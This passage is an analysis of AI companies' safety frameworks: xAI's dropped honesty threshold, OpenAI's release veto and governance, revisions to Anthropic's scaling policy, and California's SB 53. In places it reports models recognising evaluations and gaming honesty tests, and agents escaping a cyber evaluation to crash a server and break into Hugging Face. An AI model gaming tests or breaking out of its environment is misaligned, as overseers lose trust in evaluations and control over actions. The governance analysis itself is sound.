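xAI (2026) dropped the MASK rule from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, which has no numerical threshold for releasing a model. The company now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a "margin of security", and its decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In some ways this is a better framework. xAI now commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and its judgement takes account of how reliable the tests were. It also still measures honesty, since the cards for Grok 4.6 and its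 predecessor, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, both list a test called "MASK-Rectified". But the framework no longer ties a release to the score, and an outsider can't point to a result that would count as a failure.

There is a reasonable case for this kind of change. A company that fixes a number before it understands the risk may end up working to meet the number instead of reducing the risk. An arguable example is xAI's only numerical rule about loss of control, which relies on MASK, a test that may have little to do with the worst outcomes. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who shares the Cato Institute's worry about standards that policymakers write in advance and thinks technologists should take the lead.

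Precise thresholds are also easy to game. A developer could train a model on MASK's public questions, or train it to dodge them, since an evasive answer doesn't count as a lie. It could also tell the model to be honest, an instruction that improved the honesty of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2% in tests by Ren and colleagues. Such an instruction is a real safeguard if the company keeps it in place after release, but the published score looks the same if the company adds it only for the test. The model may also game the test without anyone's help if it recognises that it is being tested. In xAI's automated audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be in a test at a rate of 9%, and xAI accepts that the model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

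Thresholds also put pressure on the people who run the tests. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But the more a company stands to lose from failing a test, the less an outsider should trust the company's own grading.

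These are good reasons to distrust a single number that a company chooses and measures by itself, but weaker reasons to have no number, because most of the problems have partial remedies. An outside evaluator could test the version the company plans to release, with the instructions customers will get, and include questions the developer has never seen. Ren and colleagues already hold back 500 questions to detect models that have learned the public ones. A company that worries about fixing a threshold too early could have it expire every year, so that the company has to defend or replace it.

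A company could also combine a threshold with judgement by keeping the right to hold back a model that passes while giving up the right to release one that fails. Under such a rule, xAI could still have decided that MASK was the wrong test for a coding model, but it would have had to change the test before releasing Grok Code Fast 1. Instead, it published a failing score and released the model. Outsiders could at least see that the score conflicted with the rule, because the rule still included a numerical threshold in August 2025.

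## Finding who can stop a release, and who can overrule them

A failing test score stops a release only if somebody has the power to hold the model back and uses it. Safety documents often mention several bodies with similar names, such as a safety council, an advisory group and a board committee, and readers can easily mistake one that gives advice for one that gives orders. To tell them apart, a reader can write down who holds each of six rights: to propose a release, advise on it, decide, veto it, waive the rule, or only be told the decision.

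OpenAI is a good company to practise on because two different kinds of document describe its arrangements. The first is its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote by itself. The second is a memorandum that its nonprofit parent signed in October 2025 with California's attorney general, who was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure. The table draws on both.

| Right | Question to ask | Who holds it at OpenAI |
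|---|---|---|
| Propose | Who wants to go ahead? | The company, OpenAI Group PBC |
| Advise | Whose opinion can others reject? | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide | Whose "yes" is enough if nobody objects? | OpenAI's leadership |
| Veto | Who can turn that "yes" into a "no"? | The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Waive | Who can let a model through against the rule or the advice? | Leadership can override the advisory group. No clause in the memorandum lets leadership override the committee |
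| Be told | Who hears about a decision without a right to change it? | The attorney general, when the nonprofit changes the committee's authority |

Someone with a veto is less free to use it if they gain from the release or if the people who want the release can remove them. The FAA inspector who approves an airline's equipment list has neither problem, because he works for the government and the airline can't dismiss him. A head of safety who owns shares in the company and reports to its chief executive has both, however firmly the framework is worded.

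### The advisory group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it approves the threat models and recommends which safeguards a model needs, but "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced this version, says the group may recommend anything from approving a deployment to adding stronger protections, and that leadership makes the final decision.

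The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine AI companies, recommends removing leadership's power to override the group. This would probably help less than it seems to, because its members would still work for the people whose plans they had blocked. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the group as an adviser, since people who can't block anything may speak more freely, and a chief executive who makes the final decision can't blame a committee for it. But for this to protect anyone, leadership should have to give written reasons when it rejects advice, and someone outside management should read them.

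The group's role also has little legal protection. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI risks penalties under the California law if it breaks this second framework. However, the coalition says the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards appears only in the first document. OpenAI could therefore stop consulting the group at less legal risk than if both documents included that responsibility.

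### The committee with a veto

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, benefits all of humanity. It later planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, each set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General (2025) made the agreement with the nonprofit in a memorandum dated 27 October, and Delaware announced its statement of no objection the next day. These are the clauses in the memorandum that matter most for a release:

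- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the risk thresholds would permit the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must "consider only the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
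- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly receive.
- Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director must stay off the company's board.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same conditions.

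The committee can halt a model that has passed its tests. That power is stronger than any in an ordinary safety framework, where passing is usually enough for release. But no clause forbids the committee to approve a model that fails.

California's attorney general can take a dispute under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, but it sets no penalty, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The contract behind the committee's approval right is harder to enforce, because the parties to it are the nonprofit and the company. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the nonprofit seems unlikely to sue, which in practice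 leaves outside enforcement of the veto to the two attorneys general.

This is still much firmer than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can change by itself and was already changing in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But the memorandum has a weakness in its notice requirements. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or a new mission for the company. For a material change to the committee's authority, it only has to give "advance notice", with no minimum period. The attorney general could object that the same clause promises the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases, but he might have to argue this in court after the change had taken effect.

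### Whether the memorandum binds OpenAI

The attorneys general presented their conditions as real constraints. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Rob Bonta said he had secured concessions which ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The advocates' *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but concluded that OpenAI could not ignore or dilute the conditions without risking legal action. It also expected closer supervision than before, because the attorneys general could now enforce specific terms as well as the directors' general duties. That seems right, since it is much easier to prove that a company failed to publish a report than that its directors breached their duty to humanity.

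Other critics questioned the committee's independence. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, argued that it needs more. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected that the same people can serve on both boards and saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more hopeful. He expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", but thought much would depend on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI.

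Outsiders also don't know what the veto covers. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 document for the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published that document. Not For Private Gain found in its 2026 review that OpenAI also has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter or disclosed the contract that should contain the approval right. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval to run a risky test on an unreleased model.

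The committee is only moderately independent. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also holds a warrant for additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant could lead the committee to favour speed. The temptation is weaker because the money belongs to the nonprofit and not to the committee's members, but delaying a profitable model would still delay income for their own charity.

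Removal is a bigger concern. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so he has a career outside OpenAI, but the memorandum doesn't protect him from dismissal. The people who could replace him are presumably his fellow directors on the nonprofit's board, most of whom also sit on the company's board. Committee members who sit on both boards could also lose their company seats if they blocked a lucrative release. Shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

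OpenAI's history suggests that formal powers can be weaker than they seem. In 2023, the nonprofit's board used its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he soon returned. CalMatters reports that board members afterwards quit or lost influence.

Both sides are partly right. The memorandum makes it hard for OpenAI to abolish the committee's veto, but does much less to ensure that the committee uses it. The rule that directors must consider only the mission limits their reasons for approving a model, but to enforce it, an attorney general would need evidence of their actual reasons.

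### What the committee did with its power

Shortly after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. In the interview, which The Independent carried in *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Not For Private Gain quotes his May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

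This is the best public evidence that the veto works, but it is fairly thin, because the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays the company didn't much mind.

The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so a few part-time directors may be supervising thousands of employees with whatever help the company gives them. The nonprofit could change this, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the personnel and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

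The coalition also complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI seems to have addressed this soon afterwards by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked there until 2021. He joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that a day later Christiano announced that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who says that publicly in his first week is unlikely to approve everything he is shown.

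OpenAI has defended its conduct in general terms. When California sued it in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Two days after the suit, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. The company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. These are real checks if OpenAI applies them consistently. But the company is vague about who oversees them, since its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and "overseen by" the committee. If "may" means that review is optional, OpenAI can clear a model without consulting the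 advisory group.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic divides authority between a responsible scaling officer and a trust. The officer is an employee who oversees how the company applies its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that such roles are rare among AI companies. An officer inside the company can act before a release becomes hard to stop. But an officer who blocks a launch may be opposing the person who decides whether they keep their job.

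The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, so they don't profit from a launch. The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, but this is a slow way to stop a particular model, because the trust would have to replace directors and the new directors would then have to intervene. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

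Google DeepMind's executives can surely stop a release, but an outsider can't name anyone who could stop one if the executives wanted to go ahead. The Future of Life Institute found it "unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". It recommended that the company establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

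The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Those grades also cover whistleblowing, so they are only a rough guide to who can block a release.

### How a veto fails in practice

A veto is of little use without a rule for when to consider using it. The memorandum gives OpenAI's committee the authority to require safeguards, but doesn't list events that must come before the committee. The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show why this matters. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face later that month. The public doesn't know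 whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. A better rule would stop the evaluation after any escape from a test environment until the committee's chair agrees in writing to restart it. Nobody would then have to decide during an incident whether it was serious enough to report.

The committee may also learn of a decision only after somebody has made it. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, which was sensible but came too late to prevent it. Words such as "oversight" and "review" don't specify whether a body acts before or after the event, so a reader should compare dates where available. If the company gave customers access to a model on Monday and the committee met on Thursday, the committee was told about the release after it happened. Telling the committee afterwards is good enough for some decisions, such as a small update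 to a model already on sale, because a committee that had to approve all of these in advance would have less time for the dangerous ones. A new model that may have crossed a threshold needs the committee's approval before release.

The hardest failure to detect is a waiver that leaves no record, because a model that somebody let through then looks exactly like one that met the rule. In 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require the committee to document its important decisions as it made them, with evidence that it had considered only the mission. Confidential minutes would be enough, since the attorneys general could read them without exposing the company's secrets.

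OpenAI's framework, for example, requires it to halt development of a model with "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI put its model Astra in that category on 1 September 2026 in *Path to Astra*, and the coalition objected that the framework still didn't specify any safeguards for that level. OpenAI did describe the protections it was applying to Astra, so it may have met the condition that way. To tell whether OpenAI followed the rule or waived it, an outsider would need to know who judged those protections adequate, when, and on what evidence.

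## Comparing versions: whether a rule survives when it becomes costly

A company that doesn't want to waive a rule can rewrite it instead. Outsiders can detect a rewrite more easily than a secret waiver, because the company usually publishes both texts. But a company announcing a new version has every reason to talk about what it has added. To find out what it has removed, a reader has to compare the versions directly:

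1. Collect every dated version, including the first. Some companies overwrite the old text at the same web address, so this may take an archive.
2. Line up the clauses by subject, not by page, and include footnotes and appendices. If a version has nothing on a subject, leave the cell blank.
3. Mark each change as stronger, weaker or clearer. If the company calls a change a clarification, look for a case in which the old and new wording give different answers. If such a case exists, the company has changed the rule.
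4. Find out whether the company explained the change, and who approved it.
5. Estimate how soon a model would have met the old threshold. Dropping a rule years before it could apply may only be tidying up. Dropping it just before it applies suggests that the cost was the reason.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best document to practise on. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It has issued at least nine versions since September 2023 and keeps the old ones online with notes on what changed.

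### The pause commitment of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based the first version on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model at a higher level needed tighter security before Anthropic could continue training it, and stronger safeguards before release. Whenever the company could build models that it could not yet protect, it would "pause the scaling" or delay deployment.

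Some of the supporting clauses were demanding. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. The tests would give a warning well before the model reached the dangerous level. Anthropic expected "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, says that the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the pause commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

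In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

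### Smaller changes before the rewrite

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024, it reported where it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the promised safety margin. The new version extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. Both changes weakened the policy, but Anthropic gave plausible reasons. Rushing had made the tests worse, and nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. The new version still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

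Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, shows why a comparison of versions should include the footnotes. Anthropic described it as a "minor revision", but it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. The new version excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. It therefore no longer covered an engineer with such access who copies the weights to sell them, so the change was more than a clarification. Anthropic argued that the few employees who could do this hardly affect the risk, since the main danger is large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but the change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard.

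Another footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reversed the position on competitors. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The pause commitment was therefore already conditional nine months before Anthropic rewrote the policy, though the opening summary didn't mention this.

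### What version 3.0 dropped and what it added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with two earlier versions.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equally good interim measures. Failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Weaker |
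| Dangerous models elsewhere | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards | Help determine whether Anthropic must delay | Weaker |
| Doubt about whether the rule applies | Pause and investigate after a warning sign | Treat the model as over the threshold | Use "best judgment" | Weaker |
| Theft of weights by a state | Full standard left for later | Protection required "at minimum" for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Similar protection recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans security research and closer monitoring | Weaker |
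| Public account of risks | Test results "where possible" | Summaries of internal reports at release | A risk report every three to six months | Stronger |
| Outside review | Not among the procedural commitments | A roughly yearly check on procedure | The same, plus a review of some risk reports | Stronger |
| Notice of amendments | Published before they take effect | The same | Published "prior to or on" the effective date | Slightly weaker |

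The main loss, shown in the first row, is Anthropic's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now sets out recommendations for the whole industry and adds that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its list of thresholds still covers chemical and biological weapons but no longer includes radiological or nuclear ones.

Anthropic added two kinds of document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress. By 2 April it had reported meeting two of them: launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both are real work, but launching a project doesn't guarantee that it will achieve anything.

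A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. It must describe the dangers, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. This is more than most companies publish. But if Anthropic concludes that the risk is high, the policy doesn't require it to stop. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether to proceed. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This approval requirement is probably the best new check in version 3.0, because it applies to the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use.

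### The conditions that remain

An appendix to version 3.0 keeps two duties to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models. This version defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
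- If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic and one careless competitor are both a month away from a highly capable model. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and not every competitor is safe, so neither duty applies. Yet this is when the public would most want somebody to slow down. The standard of evidence also changed. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show otherwise, whereas under version 3.0, doubt about the competition favours continuing.

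Version 3.2, in April, strengthened the policy by letting the trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, includes a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations. This is a welcome statement of attitude, but the word "consider" leaves pausing to the company's discretion.

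Anthropic also revised the definition of "highly capable" in April and again in July. Under the July definition, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. A model also qualifies if the rate of AI progress doubles, the doubling plausibly comes from automated research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain, so if better methods and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it about 81 times as effective.

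This is clearer than the February definition, but the answer may have changed for one case, in which AI does much of the research while progress from other sources slows, so the overall pace stays the same. A reader could have counted that as crossing the February threshold, since progress would be much faster than it would have been without the models. Anthropic now says it would not count under the second route, because a steady pace gives no strong grounds to expect a runaway one. The definition matters because it determines when the remaining duties to delay and the mandatory outside review can apply.

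### How close the old rule was to applying

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

Crossing that threshold would not have required Anthropic to pause, although the timing looks bad. Version 2.2 required only the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections, and it published a report on a similar risk, sabotage by the model, the same day. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, was more demanding because it required protection against theft by states. If Anthropic had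 reached it without that protection, the old policy would have obliged the company to pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the dilemma it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic seems to have dropped the rule before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it, though not long before that choice became realistic.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

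Anthropic's main argument is that it faces a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back, but a developer that holds back alone achieves little. It says that if a careful company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

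Holden Karnofsky makes a different argument, based on the pressure to find that models lack dangerous capabilities. If a test result no longer forces a slowdown, testers have less reason to play down what they find, so a candid report may be more useful than a strict rule that nobody dares to trigger, even if the report stops nothing.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted this outcome in July 2024, when they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power won't keep funding a company whose safety promises get in the way of returns. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had meant all along to act only when others did, it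 could have written that.

The commenter is right about the first version. Anthropic had already considered the collective action problem in 2023, when it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" and so made promises that ignored what competitors did. In 2026 it drew the opposite conclusion from the same aim and made its promises depend on what competitors did. One thing that had changed was how soon Anthropic might have to give something up to keep its promise.

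Even so, the argument has some force, because a careful company that stops for years while others carry on might well leave the world no safer. But it is much stronger against an open-ended pause than a short one. Anthropic could have kept a promise to delay any under-protected model by, say, up to 90 days, which would have given it time to fix a security problem without leaving the field, but Version 3.0 has no such option.

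GovAI narrowly sides with Anthropic. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Gallagher and Anthropic also partly agree. Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. They disagree mainly about what a company owes the public until third parties do this.

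### The separate framework for California

A company can also weaken a promise by choosing which document to put it in. Anthropic had endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 and could have used its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it, but just before the law took effect it published a separate document for that purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, objects that this legally binding document is "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the detailed promises are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law doesn't enforce.

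In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework". It adds in a footnote that it addresses the requirements of laws that define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, such as Senate Bill 53, in "separate compliance frameworks". Breaking the policy therefore does not necessarily break the law.

The claim that the binding text is thinner rests on the Midas Project's reading of it. A reader could check this by looking in the compliance framework for an equivalent of each firm promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, starting with the duty to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, then the regular risk reports and the board's approval of arguments about competitors. Anthropic can drop any promise that has no equivalent there without changing its legal document. The comparison also depends on which version of the policy is used. The Midas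 Project compared the framework with the policy as it stood before February 2026, and version 3.0 narrowed the gap by weakening the voluntary policy.

A company has a good reason to keep two documents, since fear of legal risk might otherwise lead it to cut its more ambitious promises. Anthropic also wrote that it wanted the policy to stay focused on its most important measures against catastrophe. OpenAI has made a similar split. The arrangement is defensible as long as a company doesn't let people believe its voluntary promises are legally binding.

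### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers' commitments can also loosen depending on what competitors do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce what it is doing, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind set a looser condition in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts them. Meta's 2025 framework based its threshold on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold.

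These clauses have a serious flaw in combination, though each looks reasonable alone. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, all the others may lower theirs, and each can then cite the others as justification. OpenAI's condition limits the damage because it requires the company to stay more protective than its worst competitor. A better clause would also require the company to restore its safeguards once the competitor had fixed its own.

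In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited conditions about competitors. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks in general. They urged Anthropic to reverse the retreat on pausing in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding".

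"Weakened or voided" covers a wide range of changes, so the finding doesn't show that the four companies did the same thing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. On Anthropic, at least, readers don't have to trust the reviewers, because the company's own documents show the change. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest grade, a B-, even though the company had removed the part that would have forced it to stop.

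According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI instead endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the pause would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals didn't define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would judge. A company can therefore support a joint pause without ever having to stop development, though such a pause might do far more good than a unilateral one.

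### Telling an honest revision from a retreat

A company may weaken a rule for a good reason, such as learning that a danger is smaller than it thought or that a test doesn't measure what it was supposed to. It helps to ask whether the reason would have been just as good if the old rule had been no burden. Anthropic's reason for testing less often mostly meets this standard, because hurried tests are a problem for anyone who wants accurate results. The argument for ending the unilateral pause does not, because it depends on the downsides of pausing while others continue.

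Anthropic was fairly candid about the change, describing it in the introduction to version 3.0 and giving the main reason. The changelog was less helpful. It gave a full paragraph to the earlier insider footnote, but only one sentence and a link to an explanation for the complete rewrite. Version 3.0 is best described as an openly explained retreat. xAI's removal of its 50% honesty threshold was also a retreat in substance.

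The approval procedure did little to prevent either outcome. Anthropic's board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust, so the company that benefits from a weaker rule also makes the final decision. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which left outsiders no time to object. To show that its next revision is honest, a company could publish the draft two months early and keep the old rule for any model already in training, so that it would gain nothing from rewriting a rule just before a model reaches the threshold.

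## Finding the legal consequence: who can enforce, and what a breach costs

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and no law required OpenAI to write its Preparedness Framework. Documents like these can still lead to a fine or a court order in three ways. A statute may require a company to follow whatever framework it publishes. A consumer-protection law may punish a company whose promises mislead people. Or the promise may become part of a contract or settlement, which the other party can enforce.

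Companies rarely mention the penalty for breaking their own promises, so a reader usually has to look for it in another document. The useful details are who can bring a case, what they would have to prove, and the most a court could order.

### California's Senate Bill 53

Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

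Such a company must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law mostly lets the company choose its own approach to each. For example, a company that rarely hires outside assessors could probably comply by saying so in its framework.

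The company must then do what it has written. If its framework promises that two outside laboratories will test every model above a certain threshold before release, releasing such a model after only one laboratory has tested it is a violation, even if the model never harms anybody. If the framework promises outside testing only "as appropriate", the same release is probably not a violation. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI denied it but called its framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

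The law also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the framework itself. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

"Catastrophic" here refers only to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts as one mainly if it causes death or injury. Developers may therefore not have to report a model that breaks into another company's servers.

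A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, under the penalty section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). Only the attorney general, not a customer or a rival, can sue for the penalty. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, also names the attorney general as the enforcer. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that ignores one promise for 90 days may have committed one violation or 90. The section provides only for a monetary penalty and gives no power to block a release.

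A company may amend its framework at any time without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. An AI developer that expects to miss a commitment in March can therefore delete it in February, though this wouldn't excuse a breach that had already happened. An airline, by contrast, needs its regulator's approval before it can relax its list of equipment that may be broken when a plane flies.

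In the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature stated that it intended to create more transparency, but acknowledged that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

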